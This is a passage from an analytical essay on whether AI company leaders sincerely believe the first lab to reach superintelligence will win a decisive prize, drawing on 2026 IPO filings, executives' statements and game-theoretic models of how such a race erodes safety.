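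On that question, the document reads more like one from an ordinary company in a contested market. Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in six months, over 18 percent of its revenue, and warned that its sales might suffer because it had "limited experience" in running a direct sales force. A business that expected its lead to become permanent soon would have less reason to spend so heavily on marketing. Some journalists' opinions point the same way. Garfinkle argues that AI models could become commodities over time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, written when Anthropic filed confidentially in June, said AI was "unlikely to be a winner-take-all market", partly because most large investors would buy shares in all the leading companies.

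OpenAI has said nothing publicly to prospective investors. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, which lets regulators review a draft before anyone else sees it. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* described the offering as a way to raise more cash for the business as the AI race sped up. By late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the offering to slip to 2027.

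### A lead that feeds on itself

Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. TIME reported that he expected the first AGI before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all trying to build AI capable of recursive self-improvement. A takeoff could in principle put one firm beyond its rivals' reach, but Altman wrote in the same essay, "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world". He was predicting fast progress, which would leave the companies' order much the same if several of them advanced at once.

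In a June 2025 interview with WIRED, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis accepted that a lead of a few months might suddenly become a very large one if an AGI could write ever better versions of itself. He guessed, though, that the change would be more gradual. Racing can make sense to someone who thinks this way if the prize is large enough, even if a sudden jump in the lead is unlikely.

Amodei had already argued against the most sudden form of takeoff in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but rejected the idea that it would transform the world in days, because experiments take time, data are scarce, and people and institutions move slowly. Those limits apply less to AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code, than to curing diseases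 or building factories. His argument is therefore compatible with one lab pulling away from the others while the rest of the economy changes at an ordinary pace.

Although superintelligence is the only product of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, he described something closer to normal competition on Patel's podcast in November 2025. Once a company makes a breakthrough, he said, others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He expected firms to specialize in different kinds of work. In 2017, by contrast, he had proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

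In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's offering document, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He also reports Anthropic's claim that its business will lose to rivals if it does not get there. The 2023 pitch deck had offered investors a lasting lead. By his account, the 2026 filing also describes a threat, that a company that fails to automate its own research will fall behind one that succeeds.

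That reading deserves some caution, because a company selling shares has to list whatever could hurt it, and almost every such list includes "we may fall behind competitors". But few companies name a specific technical achievement as the condition of keeping up, and Anthropic had reported in June that Claude was writing most of its code. The statement comes closer than any other public statement by the three companies selling shares to saying that coming second in self-improvement would be ruinous. Unlike Altman's remark about the light cone, it describes a plan the company is spending money on now.

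### Power, and who would hold it

Amodei has written more about power than any other lab head, and he usually describes it as belonging to nations. "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, perhaps only temporary, lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply and scaling quickly. The coalition could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. He hoped the democracies might turn their temporary lead into a lasting one.

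In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses might be only a year or two away if current trends continued, and that AI would then probably be any country's "dominant source of military and economic power". In his example, a nation with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research, and still have 70 million left. He compared a country facing a rival three years ahead of it to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to keep that advantage by sharing chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and denying both to adversaries.

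Amodei's comparison describes a decisive prize, but it assumes a three-year lead. The leading American labs have recently been only months apart. By his example, a firm that reaches powerful AI slightly before its American competitors would not dominate them, while the United States might dominate a country that had fallen well behind. AI self-improvement could change this, because a few months might bring what used to be years of progress. Without self-improvement, his argument gives governments a much better reason to race than it gives companies.

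Amodei lists AI companies among those who might seize power. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to do in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Kahn (2026) covered in January in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In June he cited the East India Company, which came to rule much of India, and the industrial giants of America's Gilded Age as businesses that had captured a state or begun to act like one. He worried that neither governments nor companies could safely be "fully entrusted" with AI. As one kind of check, he named Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

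Under the terms in the offering documents, a few people would hold much of that power. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special class of share, and letting them overrule the trust if the employees side with them. At SpaceX, Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the share sale. If either company won a decisive lead, its public shareholders would share in the profits but have very little say over how it used its power.

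Altman gave a similar warning in a post that accompanied OpenAI's confidential IPO filing. He argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). This warning is still evidence of the belief, because it would be unnecessary unless a handful of companies could control superintelligence.

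When AI companies warn governments about another country, it is usually China. TIME reported that after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" and asked for lighter regulation. An official who accepts this claim will want American labs to go faster, but has no particular reason to care which lab finishes first.

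### How the statements changed between 2019 and 2026

| Speaker | Date | Version of the belief | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2019 | Commercial: one firm might capture almost everything | Technology investors and founders |
| Altman | March 2023 | Commercial, denied: many AGIs | Podcast listeners |
| Mensch | April 2024 | Rejects the idea of AGI | Newspaper readers |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Power: democracies should gain the lead | Readers of his essays |
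| Nadella | February 2025 | Commercial, denied: buyers want several suppliers | Podcast listeners |
| Hassabis | June 2025 | Self-improvement: possible, but he expects gradual change | Magazine readers |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Commercial, denied: rivals follow and prices fall | Podcast listeners |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Commercial, denied: a few large suppliers | Podcast listeners |
| SpaceX | May 2026 | Commercial: a vast market, no stated winner | Investors |
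| Amodei | June 2026 | Power: nations first, companies also a danger | Policymakers |
| Altman | June 2026 | Power: warns against concentration | The public and future investors |
| Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads it | October 2026 | Self-improvement: needed to keep up with rivals | Investors |

In this selection, leaders assert the power version most often, usually as a warning. They discuss the commercial version twice as often, but since 2023 they have mostly denied that one firm will take all. These are prominent statements, not a systematic sample, so a full count of speeches and interviews could rank the versions differently.

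Talk of one company capturing all the profit may have faded because the market changed. In 2019 OpenAI had no significant product, so it had no real market to check its forecasts against. By 2026 several companies were selling similar systems and taking turns in the lead, and a forecast of one permanent winner would have sounded strange to customers who had switched suppliers twice in a year. Over the same period, AI self-improvement went from a theory about the future to something the labs were measuring in their own work, which explains why it has become more prominent.

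Graylin offers a less charitable explanation, writing that most lab heads and investors who expect a windfall "just talk about it privately to their friends" and that SpaceX is unusual only in being open about it. He gives no source for this. Emails from OpenAI's early years show founders speaking more bluntly in private than in public, but the founders express fear of a dictatorship at least as clearly as hope of a windfall. Company leaders also have a reason for restraint in public, since an executive who announced a plan to own most of the world economy would invite antitrust suits and new laws.

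Musk has made the boldest recent prediction about the economy as a whole, that AI will make American output ten times larger within a decade. That would take growth of about 26 percent a year. Graylin disputes this, arguing that competition would pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices. For example, if bakeries could make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf would end up costing closer to 40 cents.

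## Whether the claims are sincere or strategic

Graylin suspects that AI executives share their boldest hopes only in private, which assumes that those hopes are sincere. Many critics suspect instead that talk of an enormous prize is mostly a way to sell. Such talk does help a company. Investors will pay more for a stake in a company that might win everything, and researchers may leave comfortable jobs to join it. Officials who expect the winner to dominate the world have reason to grant permits and regulate lightly. Smaller competitors may decide that it is too late to try.

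A founder who really expected a decisive prize would say the same things to the same people as one who was bluffing, and would need their help even more. So the evidence has to come from situations where the two would probably act differently. Four tests are useful: whether leaders say the same things in private, whether they give anything up, whether their message changes with the audience, and whether they repeat it in documents that expose them to lawsuits.

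### Private remarks

Someone who is bluffing has little reason to keep it up among colleagues, so the fear of a rival in OpenAI's founding emails suggests that the fear was sincere, although Musk often used it to persuade the others to spend more. The emails are also years old, and the public has seen much less of what executives write to one another now.

The best-known recent remark comes secondhand from Gavin Baker, a technology investor, who said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in 2024 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had "evidently" told people inside the company many times, "I am willing to go bankrupt rather than lose this race." Page no longer runs Google, but he and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Even if the quotation is accurate, Page may have been thinking of protecting Google's existing business. Google earns most of its money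 from search, so it has a lot to lose if people start asking a rival's chatbot instead, whether or not anyone ever wins a decisive prize.

Some employees have confirmed that the fear of AI is sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, agreed the next day. He put the probability above 10 percent within the decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Both men knew how people inside Anthropic talk, but they were describing a danger, and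 someone can fear superintelligence without believing that the first firm to build it will keep the profits.

Graylin points to a gap between what executives claim and what their staff expect. In an April 2026 survey by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median forecast of people working at frontier labs was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 percent a year through 2030. Economists and the general public gave about the same figure. Graylin concludes that either the staff are wrong or the executives are telling a story meant for investors and government. The survey is weaker evidence than he suggests. When Karger's team asked AI experts to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast rose to 5.3 percent a year until 2050, about three times the official baseline that Graylin cites. The staff were also forecasting growth for the whole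 economy, and one firm could win nearly all of the gain even if that growth were modest.

### What the speaker gives up

A claim is more credible when the speaker gives something up for it. Coxon, for example, left the industry about ten weeks before his employer's shares began trading. OpenAI's early cap on its investors' returns may also be evidence of sincerity, though a complicated one.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. The refusal is good evidence that the company means what it says about those two uses, but weaker evidence about anything else. Anthropic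 also recovered part of the cost, because, as Graylin notes, some of OpenAI's paying users switched to Anthropic in protest at OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year. Giving up billions of dollars in new capital for the sake of safety would be evidence that Altman was sincere. But three months earlier Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported that OpenAI might delay because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered its targets from $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half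 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but he also had financial reasons to delay.

### Capital spending as evidence

The largest expense so far has been chips and data centers. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and in early 2026 it told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Amazon forecast about $200 billion. The three forecasts for 2026 total roughly $500 billion, most of it for AI. In June, Google announced plans to raise a further $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios.

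Two chief executives have defended such spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. He argued that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history.

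Zuckerberg's remark fits the belief in a decisive prize quite well. He owns about 13 percent of Meta, so his share of a $200 billion mistake would be around $26 billion, and few people would risk that much for a belief they were only pretending to hold. But a firm that is out of position isn't necessarily shut out forever. Pichai's reasoning doesn't depend on a prize, because he added that Google could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business. A company in his position might build too much simply because idle data centers cost it less than turning customers away.

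Ordinary demand explains a good deal of the spending. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. That is about 11 years of revenue at the rate of $16.8 billion a quarter that Anthropic reached in the third quarter of 2026, and it would look like a bet on something extraordinary if revenue stayed flat. But Mowshowitz notes that the quarter's revenue was 45 percent higher than the previous quarter's, and calls that a slowdown. If growth continued at that pace, which is very unlikely, Anthropic would take in about $1 trillion over the next two years. The company also told investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. With that much growth and demand, a firm could sign these contracts without considering AGI at all.

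The contracts are still a risk, because some require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Little of that money has been spent yet. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

SpaceX's spending is harder to explain by demand, because sales to existing customers could not justify it. Counting xAI, SpaceX made $20.7 billion of capital investments in 2025, including $12.7 billion for AI, according to Particle News's summary of its draft filing. The AI investment equaled about two-thirds of the company's revenue, which the Oman Observer reported as $18.7 billion. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations that year, more than SpaceX's satellite internet business earned. Musk may have been buying a chance at the prize, or he may have been preparing to sell SpaceX to investors as an AI company. Either motive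 would have produced the same budget. SpaceX can also rent out surplus computing capacity, as xAI has agreed to do for Anthropic.

A fall in demand would provide better evidence. A company that wanted only to serve its customers would cut back, while one that expected a decisive prize would keep building as long as it could borrow the money. Demand has not yet fallen far enough to distinguish the two.

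### Different messages for different audiences

Bloomberg Government reported that SpaceX was marketing itself to investors as an AI company within weeks of Musk's testimony that nobody seeking a profit should control AI. He could sincerely believe both that profit is a bad motive and that AI will be enormously profitable. It is much harder to see how he could believe profit is a bad motive and still run the company, unless he thinks every other owner would be worse.

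Anthropic's change of tone was subtler. Mowshowitz thinks that in its S-1 the company claims a great mission but otherwise tries to sound normal, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But it told both audiences much the same thing about slowing down. In June it had argued that a slowdown would probably be good if others joined, and by Mowshowitz's account it told shareholders that it would not slow down alone.

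Comparing what a company tells different audiences can show which parts of its message it adjusts for effect, but not which version it believes. An executive may talk to shareholders about revenue and to legislators about weapons because each group asks about its own concerns. A direct contradiction is stronger evidence of insincerity than a change of emphasis, but there are few contradictions on the central question of whether the first firm will take nearly everything. The clearest is between Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck and Amodei's forecast, three years later, that there will be several large suppliers.

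### Statements that investors can sue over

Investors can sue a company, its directors and its bankers over a misleading registration statement, including over statements of belief. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in such a document is untrue if the company did not really hold it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. SpaceX therefore took on a legal risk when it wrote that it believed it had found the largest market in history, though a small one, because investors would have to prove what the company's leaders were thinking.

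A company that promises too much invites lawsuits, while listing every conceivable disaster protects it from them, so a bold forecast in one of these documents is better evidence of belief than a frightening warning. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX. Those pages are at least as much evidence of careful legal work as of fear.

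Some of Musk's promises were more modest in a filing than in public. He has promoted orbital data centers as a future site for AI computing, but SpaceX told investors that its plans for them "may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. Such cautious wording is standard, so it does not prove that Musk doubts the plan.

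Anthropic grew more confident that recursive self-improvement was coming. On November 2, 2026, it amended its S-1 to say that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, and judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that its research had sped up substantially in the past without its noticing at the time. A company inventing a boast would be unlikely to admit this, since it makes its managers look inattentive.

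Skeptics cited no evidence that the claim was false, but they observed that such a filing is also an advertisement. Investors can take a warning that the next model may dramatically speed up research as a sign that the company will soon have something very valuable. Even if Anthropic is sincere, the amendment supports the belief that self-improvement is near but does not commit the company to the further claim that whoever gets there first will stay ahead.

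The legal test also misses anything that would not cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Anthropic did warn that AI could "concentrate power and wealth", but securities law gave it no particular reason to explain whether it expected to hold that power and wealth itself.

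### The charge of "doom marketing"

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping its products "as so good that they're bad". A customer who hears that a model could break into banks may conclude that it is also very good at writing software. The charge came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic published its post on slowing down within days of filing to go public.

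Critics also say that warnings of doom are meant to produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei replied later that month that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Earlier that year Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to control the industry. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun said.

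Denials from people with billions of dollars at stake are weak evidence of sincerity. The exemption for small firms is a better answer, at least to the charge about regulation. Another is that some of them gave the same warnings before they founded AI companies. Amodei was a researcher at Google when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In February 2015, months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

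Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and State of AI found the stunt theory implausible, arguing that banks preparing a share sale do not want headlines in which a senior researcher admits that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. That is a good argument about Hubinger's remarks, which Anthropic did not endorse or answer at the time, but it is less persuasive about warnings that the company itself publishes. Investors had read about catastrophic and existential risks before they bought Anthropic's shares in November. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reported that Anthropic priced those shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78.

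### Believers, and people who profit from believing

Many of the people involved are probably partly sincere and partly strategic. Frontier labs attract people who already expect AGI to matter enormously. If one AI researcher in twenty expects a decisive prize, and those who do are ten times as likely to join a frontier lab, then about a third of the lab's researchers will hold the belief even if nobody changes their mind after joining. Investors may select founders in a similar way, because someone who expects to win everything will usually make a more exciting pitch. Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

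People also come to believe what they have reason to argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied competitive debaters randomly assigned to one side of a motion. Before the debate started, they had become more confident that their side was right, and their beliefs about relevant facts had shifted in the same direction. An executive spends years arguing one side, and usually owns shares that rise in value when others accept it. The cloud companies have a similar interest. Graylin reports that paper gains and other income from stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in early 2026.

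A commentator quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* thinks Anthropic's safety justifications work on people because "to Anthropic, they aren’t justifications". On this account, the company sincerely believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that belief excuses whatever it wants to do next. Such sincerity is not very reassuring, because a company that has persuaded itself may carry on after the evidence has turned against its view, whereas a company that was bluffing would stop once the bluff no longer benefited it.

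### How a bluff can speed up the race

Executives do not need to believe in the prize for their claims about it to make others hurry. Suppose a firm thinks that winning is worth $200 billion, so that two extra percentage points of probability are worth $4 billion. It then hears a rival announce that the winner will take everything, and decides there is a one-in-five chance that the prize is really $5 trillion. The average prize is now

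0.8 × $200 billion + 0.2 × $5 trillion = $1.16 trillion,

and the same two points are worth about $23 billion. The firm still thinks the rival is probably exaggerating, but it can justify spending almost six times as much.

Money from investors who believe a founder's claims buys the same chips whether or not the founder is sincere. When Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the risk that whichever company reached the stock market first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. A competitor that sees a new data center has to respond to what the facility could do, because it cannot know what the owner privately thinks.

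Claims meant to discourage rivals can also backfire. A small startup may give up if it reads that the leaders will soon be out of reach, but a rich competitor may hurry to catch up while it still can. After the forecast in Anthropic's pitch deck became public in April 2023, Google and OpenAI kept spending, and Musk launched xAI that July.

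## How a larger prize produces faster and less careful development

A firm that believes in a decisive prize, or half believes a rival's talk of one, must decide how much caution to give up for speed. Researchers have studied that decision with simple mathematical models of a race. They specify a few competitors, what each gains by finishing first, and what everyone loses in a disaster. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

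### Trading safety for speed

The best-known of these models is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. Its score is

score = capability − safety,

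and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety of 0.4 has a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

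Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team can always win, but it has to limit its precautions so that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. Call the leader's safety s and its lead in capability L. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety just below s − L, so its chance of success, and therefore its expected payoff, is also about s − L. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − enmity. It prefers to stay behind as long as

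s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L ÷ enmity.

The leader therefore chooses a safety of L ÷ enmity, or 1 if the result is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5 its safety rises to 0.4, and with an enmity of 0.25 it rises to 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. The same team wins in all three cases, with the same capability, but it must give up more safety to stay in front when the runner-up is more desperate.

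Armstrong and colleagues also average the chance of disaster over the possible sizes of the lead. With two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, 42 percent at 0.5 and 23 percent at 0.25. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance is 83 percent, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone.

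### How a decisive prize raises enmity

A firm that believes in a decisive prize thinks second place is worth very little, which in this model means high enmity. If two firms expect the market to split 70 to 30, second place is worth 43 percent as much as first, and enmity is 0.57. With a lead of 0.2, the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.35. If both firms expect the winner to take everything, enmity is 1, and safety drops to 0.2 with the same lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, also links low enmity to a weak first-mover advantage.

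Fear of a rival raises enmity too. Musk's emails about DeepMind show very high enmity, while OpenAI's charter promises to assist a careful rival, which amounts to claiming low enmity toward such rivals.

In this model, the split of the prize affects how much teams cut corners, but its absolute size does not. If the prize doubles and the split stays the same, a team that cuts corners has twice as much to win, but also twice as much to lose in a disaster that destroys the prize. A larger prize does make ordinary accidents more worth risking, because a fine or a lawsuit costs about the same however valuable the market becomes.

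An enmity of 1 is also an odd assumption about people. Shareholders who care only about their investment may see little difference between bankruptcy and human extinction, since both leave them with nothing. But the executives making the decision would presumably rather lose to a competitor than die. Anyone who values the prize for purely commercial reasons and takes the risk of extinction seriously should therefore have an enmity below 1. To reach 1, they would have to think that a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe.

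High enmity leads to recklessness only if recklessness improves the odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger falls when differences in capability are large compared with the speed a team can gain by skimping on precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, with odds that depend on how unpredictable the technology is. When one of two evenly matched countries races at a safety of 0.85 and the other pauses, the one that races has an 82 percent chance of winning if the uncertainty is 0.1 in the model's units, but only a 54 percent chance if it is 1. At the higher uncertainty, even a very large prize might not be worth the danger.

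Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safer when teams know less about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities and zero when neither knows even its own. A team that knows its rival is just ahead can tell that a small cut in safety would win the race, while a team without that information knows only that the cut would slightly improve its odds and make its own victory more dangerous.

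### More competitors and a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise its chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance of what they call doom but delay AGI. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, more of them go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and doom is more likely when it does.

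They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the firm that wins. Firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

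A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose five equally matched firms are racing, a safe victory is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a disaster would cost every firm $300 billion. There is a 40 percent chance of disaster whoever wins. Reaching AGI is then worth

0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $300 billion = −$60 billion

to the winner, so all five would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the 40 percent risk, and expects to lose $120 billion. If it stays in, it also has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $12 billion after allowing for disaster, so it expects to lose $108 billion. It stays in. A larger prize would make dropping out even less attractive, and a smaller risk borne by everyone would not change the comparison much.

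Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely if the market is smaller than the critical size, and more likely if it is larger. A probable reason is that firms with few competitors expect AGI to be worth having, so they spend part of any extra money on protecting it. UChicago Harris reports two other ways to lower the risk: a cautious public project, and a credible promise by one firm to move more slowly, which should lead its competitors to slow down too.

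The economists assume that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, without deriving that value from anything more basic. Their result is therefore about how such a belief would affect a crowded industry.

### Three labs, with and without a contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a takeoff period to estimate how much a prize might speed up development. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that moves slowly reaches each level of capability better prepared. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

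One of the labs wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. With the baseline numbers, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, so the contest is milder than winner-take-all.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
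|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximizes their total value. One of them will win the prize in any case, so as a group they gain nothing by hurrying to win it.

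Gan explains the difference by asking how much safety an extra month must buy before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month must cut the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by 0.25 percentage points. That figure is simply the monthly discount rate. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since its rivals bear the rest, so without a contest it would insist on a cut three times as large. The contest then adds far more. The total for a racing lab is

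3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 rivals × 0.5 = 8.25%,

where 7.5 percent is the improvement in a lab's odds from each month of head start, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

This calculation multiplies the size of the prize by the value of a head start, so halving either one has the same effect. Whether the prize is half as large a share of the industry's value or a head start matters half as much, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Enormous forecasts of the AI market, such as SpaceX's, are therefore of little use on their own for predicting how hard labs will race. If customers would readily switch to whichever model was best next year, being early would do little to win that market, and a lab would have much less reason to hurry.

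How much of the extra danger comes from the contest depends on what else changes. Ending the contest alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first took full account of the danger its own research creates, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest would then close only the last 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the neglect of danger make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the risk will take more of it to win the prize. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. In a version where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent.

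These percentages depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would devote half of their computing power to capability research, and adjusted the value of a head start until the labs in the model chose exactly half. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and neglected danger do not explain. The labs' payoffs in the model also leave out revenue from customers, so if real labs were hurrying to earn it, the model would wrongly attribute their haste to the prize.

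The assumed danger matters just as much. If racing carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, the labs in the model would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a contest, because they would rather have the money sooner. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and estimates that did should be higher. Still, a lab whose leaders think the danger is slight could move as fast as the model's racing labs without believing in a decisive prize.

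If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none of the three could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab more dangerous, so no lab could leave part of the risk to its rivals. Gan shows that they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, which in the baseline means 69 months and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Actual publication is slower and less complete. Delays give the publishing lab a head start, private research restores some of the competition, and foreign competitors can read the findings too. Releasing a model's weights while keeping the research behind it private would not be enough to produce the same result.

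If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect competitors to slow down in response to a credible promise. More spending on safety also helps less than one might expect, because the racing labs respond by moving faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only to 54 percent. He therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which includes safety audits but no limits on speed, would not slow the race.

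### When a shared danger holds competitors back

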